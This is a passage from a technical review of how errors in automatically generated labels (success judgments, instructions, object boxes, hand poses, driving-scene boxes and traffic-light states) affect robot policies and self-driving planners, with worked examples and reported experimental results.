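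As the team changed the scene during training, the retrained classifier's agreement with the human confirmations dropped and then recovered, to about 96% on pushing candy and 91% on stowing a medicine box. A frozen copy fell to about 46% and 40% on the same tasks. These figures come from single runs and use the same incomplete labels as the training, so the classifier's accuracy is less certain than they suggest. The team also changed only the scene, not the kinds of failure. Still, retraining on people's confirmations evidently kept the classifier usable, while the frozen copy was no better than guessing.

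### Results over several rounds

Many systems freeze the judge to avoid confirmation bias. A frozen judge can't reinforce its own errors, though the policy can still exploit them. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a model both to act and to predict how many steps remain until the goal. One copy then practised while a frozen copy supplied the rewards, and an attempt counted as a success when the frozen copy predicted that almost no steps remained. On LanguageTable, a block-pushing benchmark, adding 10% more robot time for practice raised the success rate from 45% to 75%.

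Over the two rounds of VLAW, average success on five kinds of real task rose from 46.0% to 74.4% and then to 86.8%, so each round removed about half of the remaining failures. Guo and colleagues labelled the 50 real attempts per task in each round themselves. They used the judge, with a cautious threshold, only on imagined attempts, which a video model generated by predicting what the cameras would show. These automatically labelled attempts helped, since training on the real successes alone reached only 75.2%. The team fine-tuned the judge only in the first round and checked it on one set of 40 attempts, so nobody knows whether its error rate changed in the second round.

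In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) relied on automatic labels throughout. A real robot arm practised eight tasks, such as hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off again, and GPT-5.6 Terra judged each attempt by comparing images from before and after it. In separate tests judged by people, the success rate rose from 55% to 71.9% over five runs. The final rate was 70.4% according to GPT-5.6 Terra's verdicts. This close match suggests that the policy had not learned to exploit the judge on a large scale, although false passes and false fails could cancel out in an average. The judge had been right on all 100 image pairs in a separate check, but the team does not report checking it again on the failures that remained after training.

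In this system, wrong labels also affect which tasks the robot practises. Each task's sampling weight is one minus its recent success rate, as recorded by the judge. Suppose the arm succeeds at a task 40% of the time, and the judge passes every success and half of the failures. The recorded success rate is then 70%, so the weight is 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the robot would practise the task less often than it would with correct labels.

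Gains also stall or reverse, and wrong labels are only one possible reason. *HELP* (2026), which combines human corrections with automatically selected parts of the robot's attempts, reports over 90% success on every task except opening a refrigerator. That task levelled off at 80%, probably because of the camera's viewpoint and the mechanics. A more general reason, given in *CoachSI* (2026), is that a policy's own successes contain only what it can already do. In *F4R* (2026), success at putting a cup on a coaster fell from 60% to 50% after one round of training on failures, then rose to 90% after the next.

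*ReSkill* (2026), a system that revises a robot's task programs instead of retraining a policy, provides the clearest sign of a judging problem late in a loop. On a tool-storage task, the robot succeeded in 176 of 202 late attempts. Of the 26 failures, 24 passed all of the system's own checks. These undetected failures were only 12% of all attempts, but they were nearly all of the errors that the system still had to fix.

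## Wrong instructions, object boxes and hand poses in imitation learning

Wrong labels don't become more common during imitation learning from a fixed dataset, though they can in reinforcement learning. The harm they do depends on how much of each error remains after training averages over thousands of examples.

### What a policy learns from wrong action labels

Suppose the correct action in situation *o* is *a*\*(*o*). The labeller's version differs from it by a bias *b*(*o*), which depends on the situation, and by noise η, which averages zero in every situation:

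$$\tilde a = a^*(o)+b(o)+\eta,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\eta\mid o]=0$$

A common training loss is the squared error between this label and the policy's output *f*(*o*). Because the noise averages zero, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|f(o)-\tilde a\|^2\mid o\big]=\|f(o)-a^*(o)-b(o)\|^2+\mathbb{E}\big[\|\eta\|^2\mid o\big]$$

The policy can't change the second part. The first part is zero when *f*(*o*) = *a*\*(*o*) + *b*(*o*), so a policy with enough data learns the correct action plus the whole bias, but none of the noise.

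With *n* labels from similar situations, the expected squared miss is about *b*² + σ²/*n*, where *b* is the labels' average error and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For example, when people reach behind a cereal box for a mug, the box hides their fingers, and a hand tracker might place the hand 2 cm short on average, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) miss of a policy trained on these labels.

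| Labels from this situation | Scatter only | Scatter and 2 cm bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 cm | 3.6 cm |
| 10 | 0.9 cm | 2.2 cm |
| 100 | 0.3 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 10,000 | 0.03 cm | 2.0 cm |

Zheng and colleagues argue that scale makes up for noisy hand estimates. It makes up for the scatter in the estimates but not for the bias, so after ten thousand reaches the robot still closes its gripper 2 cm in front of the mug.

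Some errors that look like bias average out like noise. If badly calibrated headsets shift the recorded hand position left for some people and right for others, the shifts cancel over many people, as long as the wearer can't be identified from the images. The policy learns only the part of an error that can be predicted from its observations.

Some policies don't average out noise, though. Diffusion and flow-matching policies learn to sample from the whole range of recorded actions, so they can reproduce the scatter as well as the bias. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) trained such a policy to steer a point through a maze. With 50 smooth example paths, it reached the goal in 57.5% of trials. Adding 5,000 jittery paths raised this to 99.4% but made the policy's movements about twice as jerky, because it learned the jitter along with the maze.

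### How small errors add up

Action labels often describe a change from the current position. If a robot followed such labels without correcting for drift, a bias of 0.2 mm per step would put it 20 mm off course after 100 steps. Independent random errors of 0.2 mm would put it only about 2 mm off, because they partly cancel.

With a camera, the policy can see and correct its offset. If every step removes a tenth of the current offset, the offset caused by the same bias levels off at 2 mm, where each correction balances the newly added error. But the policy also learns its corrections from the labels. If those labels consistently end 2 cm short of the mug, the policy will steer accurately to that point instead of to the mug.

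Errors also compound when they take the robot into situations that the recordings don't cover. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of such an error, and the robot never recovers, so every later step is bad too. We should then expect about 37 bad steps per attempt, compared with one if each error spoiled only its own step. While errors are rare, the expected number is roughly ε*T*²/2 for an error rate ε and *T* steps, so a task twice as long has roughly four times as many bad steps. This is a pessimistic case, since real policies often recover, especially if their training data include recoveries. Even so, small errors can cause further problems in some tasks. In one of the tests by Wei and colleagues, a robot stacks blocks as high as it can, and each imprecise placement makes the next one harder.

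### Wrong instructions

A wrong instruction leaves the recorded actions unchanged but pairs them with the wrong words. NILS, the 2024 labeller from *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models*, shows how such errors arise. It labels long recordings in which a robot does one task after another, using several existing models without retraining them.

NILS first uses a VLM to name the objects in eight frames, and a detector, Grounding DINO, to draw boxes around them. If the boxes for two names overlap, NILS treats them as one object and keeps the name that the detector finds with more confidence. Other models then follow each object's outline, estimate depth and check for changes, such as a drawer opening. NILS turns these observations into stock sentences about what moved where. It cuts the recording where several signs of a finished task coincide, and a language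 model writes an instruction for each piece from its sentences.

People judged 66% of NILS's instructions correct on 14 long recordings. This rose to 84% when NILS received the true start and end of each task, so about half of its errors came from cutting the recordings in the wrong place. GPT-4o, also with the true boundaries, scored 51%, and Gemini 1.5 scored 16%.

The team then trained Octo, a diffusion policy, on recordings from BridgeData V2, once with instructions from NILS and once with instructions from crowd workers. On a real arm, the policy trained on NILS's labels succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts and the one trained on crowd labels in 18. In simulation both almost always failed, but they grasped the correct object in 30% of attempts with NILS's labels and 35% with crowd labels, compared with 11% for a policy trained on Gemini's labels. The 35% is calculated from the results for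 individual tasks; the paper gives the average as 42%. Label quality evidently mattered, although NILS's labels, which had many errors, worked nearly as well as the human labels, which also had errors.

A smaller experiment in a toy kitchen tested wrong instructions more directly. When the language model was uncertain about a clip, it generated several instructions for it. The team trained one policy without these clips and another with each clip included once per generated instruction. Over 36 attempts at 12 tasks, the first policy succeeded 17 times and the second 10 times, compared with 20 for a policy trained on human labels. The second policy attempted the right task 21 times, compared with 30 for the first. It failed all three attempts at opening the microwave and all three at closing the oven. These numbers are small, but one would expect contradictory labels to cause such a drop.

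#### A mixture of behaviours

Suppose a dataset has *N*<sub>red</sub> recordings of a robot picking up a red cup and *N*<sub>blue</sub> of it picking up a blue one, always with both cups on the table. A share *s* of each set carries the other set's instruction. A policy that reproduces the recordings in proportion to their frequency will respond to "pick up the red cup" by taking the blue one with probability

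$$P(\text{blue}\mid\text{``red''})=\frac{s\,N_{\text{blue}}}{(1-s)\,N_{\text{red}}+s\,N_{\text{blue}}}$$

If there are as many red-cup recordings as blue-cup ones and 10% of the instructions are swapped, the robot takes the wrong cup 10% of the time. If there are 100 red and 900 blue recordings, it takes the wrong cup half the time when asked for the red one, because 90 of the recordings labelled "red" show the red cup and 90 show the blue one. Swapped labels therefore affect rare instructions most, just as a success judge's errors affected rare successes most.

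A policy trained on squared error would average the two behaviours instead of choosing one. With the cups 20 cm apart and equal numbers of recordings, it would aim 2 cm to one side of the red cup. With the uneven dataset, it would reach for the empty space between the cups.

Wei and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which a robot arm had to sort red blocks into the left bin and blue blocks into the right. They had 50 demonstrations of the correct sorting and 200 of the opposite, and the policy could not tell from its observations which rule applied. When trained on the correct demonstrations alone, the policy put 98.6% of the blocks it placed in the correct bin. When trained on both sets, it put only 26.0% of them there. However, the share of blocks it placed at all rose from 62% to 87%, so it did learn about grasping from the wrong demonstrations.

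The 26% is close to the one-fifth share of correct demonstrations, but the experiment doesn't cleanly test the formula. The team also weighted the two sets. By the paper's definition, the correct set counted for 90% of the loss, so the formula would predict a far better result. The experiment also used wrong demonstrations rather than swapped instructions, although both give the policy conflicting actions for the same input.

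#### Opposite instructions

For *Vision-Language-Action Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o helped write 650,000 annotations for robot recordings, including reworded instructions and questions about the scene. It received three frames from the beginning, middle and end of each recording, and the original human instruction. To find out how much the instruction helped, the team also had GPT-4o annotate 100 random examples without it. People gave each result full marks, half marks for minor errors, or zero.

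The average score was 95.4% with the true instruction and 45.0% without it. Without the instruction, GPT-4o's most common error was to ignore what the images showed (32.5%), followed by reversing the order of events (10.2%) and inventing minor objects (5.7%). In one example it described the robot arm as a bread roll. It was evidently much better at rewording a known task than at recognising an unknown one, which fits its 51% in the NILS comparison. GPT-4o is an old model, so current error rates may be lower. Yang and colleagues didn't train a policy on the worse annotations, so their audit doesn't measure the effect on control.

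Reversed order is particularly harmful because it can turn an instruction into its opposite. Suppose a labeller reverses the order in 1% of the recordings in which a robot opens a drawer and labels them "close the drawer". Correctly labelled recordings of closing all begin with an open drawer, so the only "close the drawer" examples that begin with a closed drawer are the mislabelled ones, in which the robot opens it. If the robot is told to close a drawer that is already closed, it may well open it, even though 99% of the labels were right. A test that always starts with an open drawer would not reveal the problem.

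Giving an object the same wrong name every time can do less harm than misnaming it occasionally. NILS often mistook the banana in the toy kitchen for a sponge. If it always did so, a policy would learn to fetch the banana when asked for the sponge. The policy would have no examples labeled "banana", but its examples would not conflict, at least until someone put a real sponge in the kitchen.

### Wrong object boxes

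Some VLAs learn to locate the object before they act. In *Latent Reasoning VLA*, Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, LaRA-VLA, with boxes from an automatic pipeline. Qwen3-VL, a VLM, reads the instruction and the first image and names the object to be moved. Grounding DINO finds an object matching that name, and SAM 3, a segmentation model, follows it through the video. For the Bridge recordings, the pipeline starts from five different frames, discards outlying positions, keeps the most confident track and fills gaps by interpolation. These checks can catch a box that jumps between objects, but not one that stays on the wrong object throughout.

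The prompt for naming the object could itself cause such an error, because it limits the name to three words and rules out any mention of location. If the instruction is to move the left of two identical bowls, the name can only be something like "white bowl", which gives the detector no basis for choosing between them.

Suppose the arm moved the left bowl but the box is around the right one. In the first stage of training, the VLA learns to write a short text before the action. The text names the current subtask, gives the box as four coordinates and describes the gripper's movement. If *c* stands for this text, training raises

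$$\log p(c\mid o,l)+\log p(a\mid o,l,c)$$

The first term teaches the VLA to output the coordinates of the wrong bowl. The second teaches it to output the recorded movement after those coordinates, even though that movement went to the correct bowl. If boxes are wrong only occasionally and at random, they predict the action less reliably, so the policy should learn to rely more on the image and the instruction. If the pipeline always boxes the bowl on the right when the arm takes the one on the left, the box still predicts the action perfectly. The policy could then learn to reach for the bowl outside the box, and would reach for the wrong bowl in any scene where its own box was correct.

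LaRA-VLA's later training makes the error harder to trace. In the second stage, learned internal states gradually replace the written text, including the coordinates. The final stage trains a separate action module, together with the VLM, on the recorded actions alone. It lasts 60,000 steps in the SimplerEnv experiments, compared with 10,000 for the first stage. Because the recorded actions are correct, training on them probably weakens the influence of wrong boxes, but engineers no longer have a written box to inspect.

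The reasoning labels affect control. On four simulated tasks, LaRA-VLA succeeded in 68.8% of 96 attempts, compared with 55.2% for a version trained without reasoning. A policy trained with the reasoning but tested with it switched off reached 61.4%, so the labels seem to change the policy even when it no longer produces the reasoning. Bai and colleagues tested the reasoning as a whole without varying the accuracy of the boxes, and nobody has measured how a wrong box affects this policy.

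A box can also influence a policy whose action module never reads it. In *VLA-Δ*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 484 hours of recordings to train a policy to predict object positions, contacts and motion alongside its actions. These predictions share an internal representation with the action module, but the module doesn't take the boxes as input, and the final fine-tuning uses only actions. A wrong box can therefore change the actions only by distorting the shared representation.

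Lu and colleagues' pipeline can also misjudge distance, because it estimates how far away an object is from the depth near the object's centre. The centre of a roll of tape lying flat is a hole, so the estimate may be the distance to the table instead. Lu and colleagues automatically look for impossible depths and other inconsistencies, have GPT-5.6 review doubtful cases and check a sample by hand.

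### Wrong hand motion

Instructions and object boxes accompany actions that a robot carried out. In human video, the action label itself is an estimate. *EgoForesight* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors that can enter it, tracking error and retargeting error.

Tracking error is the difference between the estimated and the real position of the person's hand. Hidden fingers, ambiguous depth, fast movement and errors in the camera's estimated path all add to it.

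Retargeting means converting human motion into joint angles for a robot hand. Even with perfect tracking, an error remains because the robot's palm, finger lengths and joints differ from the person's. The robot may be unable to match the wrist pose, fingertip positions and finger directions all at once, so the conversion has to compromise. The same human pose gives nearly the same error every time, so retargeting error is mostly bias, and more video won't remove it.

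Zhang and colleagues converted 715 hours of EgoDex, a dataset of tracked hand motion, into robot hand poses. Their software lengthens the segments of the human fingers by 10% to 31% and searches for the 22 joint angles that bring the robot's fingers closest to the lengthened ones. When the thumb comes within 4 cm of another fingertip, the search gives more weight to matching the fingertips, since the person may be pinching something. But it doesn't account for the object, so the robot's fingers could end up inside it or just short of it.

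Two of the later steps reduce jitter or gaps but introduce a new bias. A smoothing filter gives each new estimate a weight of 0.2 and the previous output a weight of 0.8. When a finger moves at a steady speed, the label lags by four frames, or about 0.13 seconds. If the tracking fails a validity check, the software repeats the last joint angles. It records the failure, but this doesn't by itself exclude the frame from training. The policy may then learn that the fingers stay still at the moment when they actually close around an object and disappear from view.

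Most of the human video in EgoForesight, 20,000 hours from the team's own collection, is labeled with wrist movements and fingertip positions instead of robot joint angles. These labels contain tracking errors, but not the errors of fitting 22 robot joints.

### Training on doubtful actions

EgoForesight borrows Ambient Diffusion Policy's idea that a doubtful label can still be useful in some parts of training. To train a diffusion policy, engineers add random noise to a recorded sequence of actions and teach the network to remove it. Heavy noise hides small details, so the network learns the overall route from heavily corrupted examples and the fine movements from lightly corrupted ones. In Ambient Diffusion Policy, Wei and colleagues use doubtful recordings only at the noise levels where they agree with good ones. One way to find the lower limit for heavy noise is to train a classifier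 to distinguish the two kinds of recording, then add noise until it no longer can.

In the maze, they used the jittery paths only under heavier noise. The policy still reached the goal in 99.5% of trials and moved as smoothly as the policy trained on smooth paths alone. In the sorting task, they used the wrong demonstrations only under light noise, where the network learns how to grasp but not which bin to choose. The overall success rate was 93.3%, compared with 22.7% when they used all the data at every noise level and 61.0% with the correct demonstrations alone.

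Heavy noise hides jitter much better than it hides a lasting offset. The team's proof that noise quickly makes the two kinds of data alike assumes that both already share the same slow, large-scale features. A hand-pose label that is 2 cm short for the whole reach violates this assumption, so hiding the error would take much more noise.

#### Reliability weights and stronger corruption

Zhang and colleagues replace the fixed limits with a gradual rule. They give each data source a reliability *q* between 0 and 1, and mix each action label with random noise ε:

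$$x=(1-\tau)\,\tilde a+\tau\,\varepsilon$$

A lower *q* makes high values of τ more likely. In the main training run, the reliability *q* is 1 for robot data and 0.2 for human video. On average, the label makes up 40% of this mixture for robot data and 22% for human video, so on human video the policy has to rely more on the current image and on a partly corrupted preview of the future. The method also multiplies the loss on each action by *q*, so an error on human video counts a fifth as much as one on robot data. Wei and colleagues make special use of doubtful data under light noise, but this team does not, because fine finger movements may not carry over to a robot hand.

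Neither measure removes bias. Suppose that 90% of the labels for a particular reach come from human video and are 2 cm short, while the other 10% come from a robot and are correct. If the policy learned one average for both, it would stop 1.8 cm short with equal weights and 1.3 cm short with a weight of 0.2 on the human labels. If no robot data covered that reach, it would stop 2 cm short whatever the weight. EgoForesight also receives information about which body is acting, so it may be able to separate the two sources where it has robot data. Strong corruption doesn't remove bias either. When τ is 1, the input contains no information about the label, so the best guess is the average label, including its bias. Zhang and colleagues' analysis assumes noise that averages zero, and they acknowledge that source weights don't correct systematic retargeting errors.

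#### Learning from the outcome

The third part of EgoForesight uses later frames of the video, which show where the hand and objects ended up even if the hand tracker was wrong. During training, a second copy of the action network, the teacher, receives the current image and the true future image, both as features from a vision model. The policy being trained, the student, receives a corrupted version of the future. It learns to make its early internal features resemble the teacher's deeper ones, which depend on what changed in the scene.

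The teacher starts with training on robot data and selected human video, before the 20,000 hours are added. This could help with bias, since a video of fingers touching the mug contradicts a label that has them stopping 2 cm away. But the teacher also receives the noisy action label, and its parameters are a running average of the student's, so errors the student learns can reach the teacher.

#### Results

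Zhang and colleagues compared EgoForesight with the same model without these measures, using the same data and the same amount of training. They then fine-tuned both on robot demonstrations. With 30,000 hours of pretraining data, EgoForesight's squared error in predicting a human operator's actions on a real robot was 20.5% lower, so its typical distance from those actions was about 11% smaller. On 24 simulated household tasks from RoboCasa, with 100 demonstrations each, its success rate was 66.0%, which was 8.1 percentage points higher. The advantage grew with the amount of data, although the team tested only three sizes.

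To separate the effects, they repeated the RoboCasa test with a tenth of the pretraining data.

| Pretraining | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither measure | 52.0% |
| Reliability weights and stronger corruption | 54.3% |
| Learning from outcomes | 56.3% |
| Both | 58.6% |

Each figure comes from 1,200 attempts, so a gap of two points could be chance, but a gap of six or more is unlikely to be. Reliability values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all gave about 54%, so the exact value hardly mattered. A version that kept the stronger corruption but dropped the lower weight on the loss also gave about 54%, so if the reliability settings help, it is probably because of the corruption.

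Learning from outcomes gave the larger gain, but label errors may not explain all of it. The team also fine-tuned the fully pretrained model on simulated robot demonstrations, whose actions needed no hand tracking. Success was 72.8% with the method on during this stage and 70.7% with it off. None of the experiments adds a known bias to the hand labels, so they can't show how much of a 2 cm miss EgoForesight would correct.

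The order of the data had an effect of similar size. Training on the better data first and then adding the 2,000 hours of human video in the smaller dataset gave the 58.6% in the table. Training on everything from the start, with the same measures, gave 54.3%.

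## Automatic labels in self-driving datasets

The action labels in a self-driving dataset come from the car's own instruments, which record the path the human driver took, so hand tracking isn't needed. The automatic labels describe the car's surroundings, such as other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. A driving policy, or planner, can take these labels as input. Simulators rebuild scenes from them, and benchmarks use them to decide whether a planner hit anything. A wrong bounding box can therefore affect both what a planner learns and how well it appears to drive.

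### Labelling after the drive

A car in traffic must detect a cyclist within a fraction of a second, using only what its sensors have recorded so far. Software that labels the recording later has more time and can use frames from after the moment it is labelling. Developers call this offline or offboard labelling. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes Waymo's version, which works on lidar scans, clouds of points measured by lasers.

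A neural network first detects the objects and puts a 3D box around each one, using the current scan and the four before it. A tracker then links the boxes into one track per object. Finally, other networks refine the boxes using the rest of the track. For a parked car, the software merges the points from all the scans and fits a single box, so later scans can fill in a side that the first ones missed. For a moving car, it corrects each box using the points and boxes before and after it in the track.

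The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the box shares with the correct box divided by the volume the two cover together. For parked vehicles, 74% of the detector's boxes had an IoU of at least 0.7 before refinement, and 82% did afterward. For moving vehicles, the share rose from 82% to 86%.

Qi and colleagues also had three experienced people relabel five recordings. Against the original labels, the people's vehicle boxes had an average precision (a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall) of 86.5, and the automatic boxes had 85.4. At a stricter IoU threshold of 0.8, the people scored 60.5 and the automatic boxes 56.9, a gap that came mostly from inaccurate heights in the automatic boxes. The people's score fell too, so people evidently also disagree about a vehicle's exact edges. The pipeline's remaining failures included sitting pedestrians,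 heavily hidden objects and things shaped like cars. These errors are systematic, since a sitting pedestrian, for example, is hard to detect in every recording.

### The boxes in nuPlan

nuPlan, with 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities, uses the same three steps. Its paper, *Towards learning-based planning*, dates from 2024, but the dataset is still in use. For *DriveZero* (2026), a team at Xiaomi turned nuPlan recordings into simulated worlds in which a planner learned to drive by reinforcement learning.

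The nuPlan team tested its detector and a lighter one, of the kind that runs on a vehicle, on 91 scenes labelled by people. The table shows their F1 scores as percentages.

| | Onboard type | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles up to 7 m long | 72.0 | 86.2 |
| Longer vehicles | 63.9 | 74.8 |
| Pedestrians | 59.5 | 75.1 |
| Traffic cones | 68.7 | 78.3 |
| Average of seven classes | 64.1 | 74.9 |

Tracking also improved. The offline tracker searches for a lost object for 2 seconds instead of 0.4, so a car that passes behind a van is more likely to keep its identity. The number of identity changes fell from 9,779 to 2,129.

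Boxes can be imprecise even with an F1 of 86.2, because a vehicle box needed an IoU of only 0.7, seen from above, to count as correct. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.9 m wide, that allows a box to be 79 cm too far forward or 33 cm too far to one side. An IoU of 0.9 would allow only 24 cm forward or 10 cm sideways. At that threshold, refinement raised the F1 for vehicles from 21.3 to 33.4, so most boxes still missed it.

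nuPlan refines only vehicle boxes. A small number of its pedestrians and cyclists move at unrealistic speeds, which the team suspects comes from noisy labels. The team also left out night driving and heavy rain because its perception system would have been less accurate. A planner trained on nuPlan therefore gets no wrong labels from those conditions, but no examples of them either.

### Training a planner on noisier boxes

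The nuPlan team used UrbanDriver, a planner that imitates human drivers, to test how much box accuracy matters. They added random errors to the size, position and heading of the boxes, and set the spread of these errors by comparing offline detections with onboard ones. One copy trained on the original boxes and another on the noisy ones. Both then drove in simulation, where their decisions moved the car and other vehicles reacted. The simulation score runs from 0 to 1 and covers collisions, progress, comfort and several other criteria.

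| | Original simulation | Perturbed simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original boxes | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Trained on noisy boxes | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Training on noisy boxes cost 0.07 in the original simulation, while adding noise only during the test cost 0.03. Random errors in an action label average out over many examples, but random errors in a planner's input don't. Suppose the correct response to a quantity *x* is *kx*, and the planner receives *x* plus independent noise. The best linear fit then has the slope

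$$k'=k\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\eta^2}$$

where σ<sub>x</sub> and σ<sub>η</sub> are the standard deviations of *x* and of the noise. If parked cars stick out into the lane by amounts that vary by 50 cm, and the boxes are off by 30 cm, the planner learns 74% of the correct response. When a car sticks out 50 cm further than usual, the planner moves over by an extra 37 cm, however much data it had.

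This may explain the lower score in the original simulation, but it doesn't explain why the second planner also did worse in the perturbed one. A weaker response is the best one when the input really is noisy, so the second planner should have done better there.

The main limit of the test is that the noise was added uniformly, rather than concentrated on distant or half-hidden cars. The noise also moved and resized boxes but didn't delete or invent any. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) does test missed and invented traffic elements, such as lights, and reports that its planner got worse only gradually. But those errors were in the input the planner received while driving, not in its training data.

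Direct comparisons of human and automatic labels mostly concern object detectors. In one by Qi and colleagues, a detector trained on human labels had an average precision of 71.2. Training on only a tenth of those labels lowered it to 64.3, and adding automatic labels for the other nine tenths raised it to 70.0. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) found a larger gap between human and automatic labels on BDD, a driving dataset, than on any other dataset it tested, probably because the labelling models had seen few images from a driver's viewpoint.

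That study also found that the most accurate labels don't always train the best detector. On a set of everyday photographs, keeping only boxes with a confidence above 0.5 produced labels with an F1 of 0.785, and the detector trained on them scored 0.681. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 reduced the labels' F1 to 0.715 but raised the detector's score to 0.715. Many of the extra boxes were false, but fewer real objects went unlabelled. A missing box may do more harm here than a false one because it teaches the detector to treat a real object as background.

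### Smoothed tracks and hidden road users

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains traffic recordings for training and testing models that predict movement, also has offline labels. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, checked vehicle positions in five recordings and found errors about as large as those of human labellers. However, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the dataset with helicopter video of driverless taxis in Phoenix and found that the dataset had too few short gaps between vehicles and too little abrupt braking. They suspect that the offline software smooths these events out.

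The difference could also have causes other than smoothing. The Waymo recordings were made in several cities before 2021, while the video is from 2023, and the taxis' software had changed in between. The software change wouldn't explain a difference in human driving between datasets. When a queue set off at a junction, the second human-driven car followed 2.89 seconds after the first in Waymo's data, compared with 2.31 seconds in an older traffic-camera study. But the junctions were different, and the gaps between human drivers in the Phoenix video did not differ significantly from those in Waymo's data.

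If smoothing is the cause, a planner could learn from information that it won't have on the road. Suppose a driver brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.4 seconds, and the software averages speed over a one-second window centered on each moment. The track then shows braking of at most 3.2 m/s², starting half a second before the driver touched the pedal. Waymo's refinement is more complicated than a plain average, but any method that uses later frames can let later events affect earlier labels.

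Labels can also omit road users who are temporarily out of sight. Training on nuScenes, another driving dataset, normally excludes boxes that contain no laser or radar points. In *BeyondSight*, Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 30% of road users are completely hidden at any moment. A planner trained without labels for hidden road users can learn to treat a pedestrian who walks behind a van as gone. The team automatically filled in the missing labels using each road user's movement before and after the gap, which raised the number of boxes from 932,000 to 1.33 million. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell from 0.61 m to 0.54 m. The team also redesigned the planner to remember hidden road users, so the new labels may account for only part of the improvement.

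### Traffic lights inferred from traffic

The nuPlan software infers the state of a traffic light from the traffic rather than detecting it directly. It labels a light green if traffic is moving and red if the cars approaching it are braking or standing still. Amber counts as green, and a light with no traffic to infer from is labeled "unknown".

The team tested the method on about 1,000 frames they had labelled by hand, and it got 68.7% of the traffic-light states right. YOLOv3, an older camera-based detector that they had not tuned on nuPlan, was a weak baseline and got 66.4% of the lights it could see right. The method's main advantage is that it recovered 5.2 times as many states as YOLOv3. But almost a third of the method's states were wrong, so a planner can't rely on them much.

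The software is especially error-prone when lights change. It infers changes late because drivers take a moment to set off after a light turns green, and some are still crossing after it turns red. To compensate, the software shifts each inferred change earlier by a fixed amount of time. The remaining errors are systematic because they recur at the same stage of every cycle and depend on how drivers react.

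The nuPlan paper does not measure how this affects a planner, but the method may teach a planner the wrong timing. Suppose the first car in a queue takes 2 seconds to reach the junction after it starts moving. If the software assumes the light turned green 1 second before the car reached the junction, the light in the data is still red when the car sets off. A planner that copies many such starts could learn to set off on red. If the software assumes 3 seconds instead, the light in the data always turns green 1 second before the car sets off, even if the driver actually took 5 seconds to react. The planner would then learn nothing about how much reaction times vary.

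Waymo's dataset takes its light states from cameras, which leads to different errors. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* that 71.7% of the states were missing or unknown, mainly because the car's cameras capture only the lights facing it. Based on the recorded states, someone ran a red light in 15.7% of the scenes with signals, an implausibly high rate. These gaps may be one reason why the light states hardly helped in an experiment by Ettinger and colleagues. Adding them to a model that already used the map and the interactions between vehicles cut its average error in predicting vehicle paths from 1.36 m to 1.34 m.

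Yan and colleagues filled the gaps by inferring the lights' states from traffic, as nuPlan does, but they also ruled out green lights for conflicting directions. Red-light running fell to 2.9% of scenes. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the method chooses states that fit the traffic, which would lower the figure even if some states were wrong. In a simulated junction, where the true states were known, the method was right 96% to 98% of the time. The errors in that test were random and the drivers were simulated, so real junctions are probably harder.

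### Written reasons for a manoeuvre

Some newer planners learn to write a reason, such as "steer left because cones block the lane", before they choose a path, and a vision-language model usually writes the training examples. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026), two people checked such labels for 195 complex scenes. Of the labels a model had written in a single pass, 80.5% had both correct reasoning and correct manoeuvres.

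In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of labeller affects the trained planner. Either GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-VL-32B, a smaller open model, labelled recordings of roadworks with a manoeuvre and a reason. In some runs, the labeller also received a list of objects detected by other vision models. The planner, a smaller vision-language model, then learned to output a reason, a steering direction and a path. The correct path always came from the recorded drive, so only the reason and the direction depended on the labeller. In a second training stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the planner when its path matched its stated direction.

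The table shows the average distance from the human driver's path, in pixels. A planner that learned only the paths had an error of 12.10.

| Labeller | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with object list | 11.01 | 10.68 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with object list | 11.58 | 10.81 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 11.37 | 11.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 11.66 | 11.03 |

With the object list, the gap between the labellers shrank from 0.57 to 0.13 pixels. Jiang and colleagues conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning tolerates noisy labels and that cheaper labellers can replace expensive ones. The path errors support this, at least for these two labellers. But the reward only compares the planner's stated direction with its path, so it can't correct a false reason. A planner that says it is steering left because of cones that aren't there would still get the full reward if its path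 goes left.

The experiment also doesn't show how path error depends on the rate of wrong labels, because the team did not measure that rate for each labeller. GPT-5.2 decided which labels to keep, including its own. Collision rates showed the opposite pattern before reinforcement learning, when 11.5% of the paths from the planner trained on GPT-5.2's labels with the object list hit an obstacle, compared with 8.4% for its Qwen counterpart. Afterwards, the rates were 7.0% and 7.4%.

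### Tests that use the same labels

A test can hide errors in the training labels if its own labels come from the same source. nuPlan's simulation takes its other road users from the automatic labels. If the labeller misses a sitting pedestrian, the planner can drive through that spot without losing points. Wrong traffic-light labels don't directly lower the score either, because the score has no term for running a red light.

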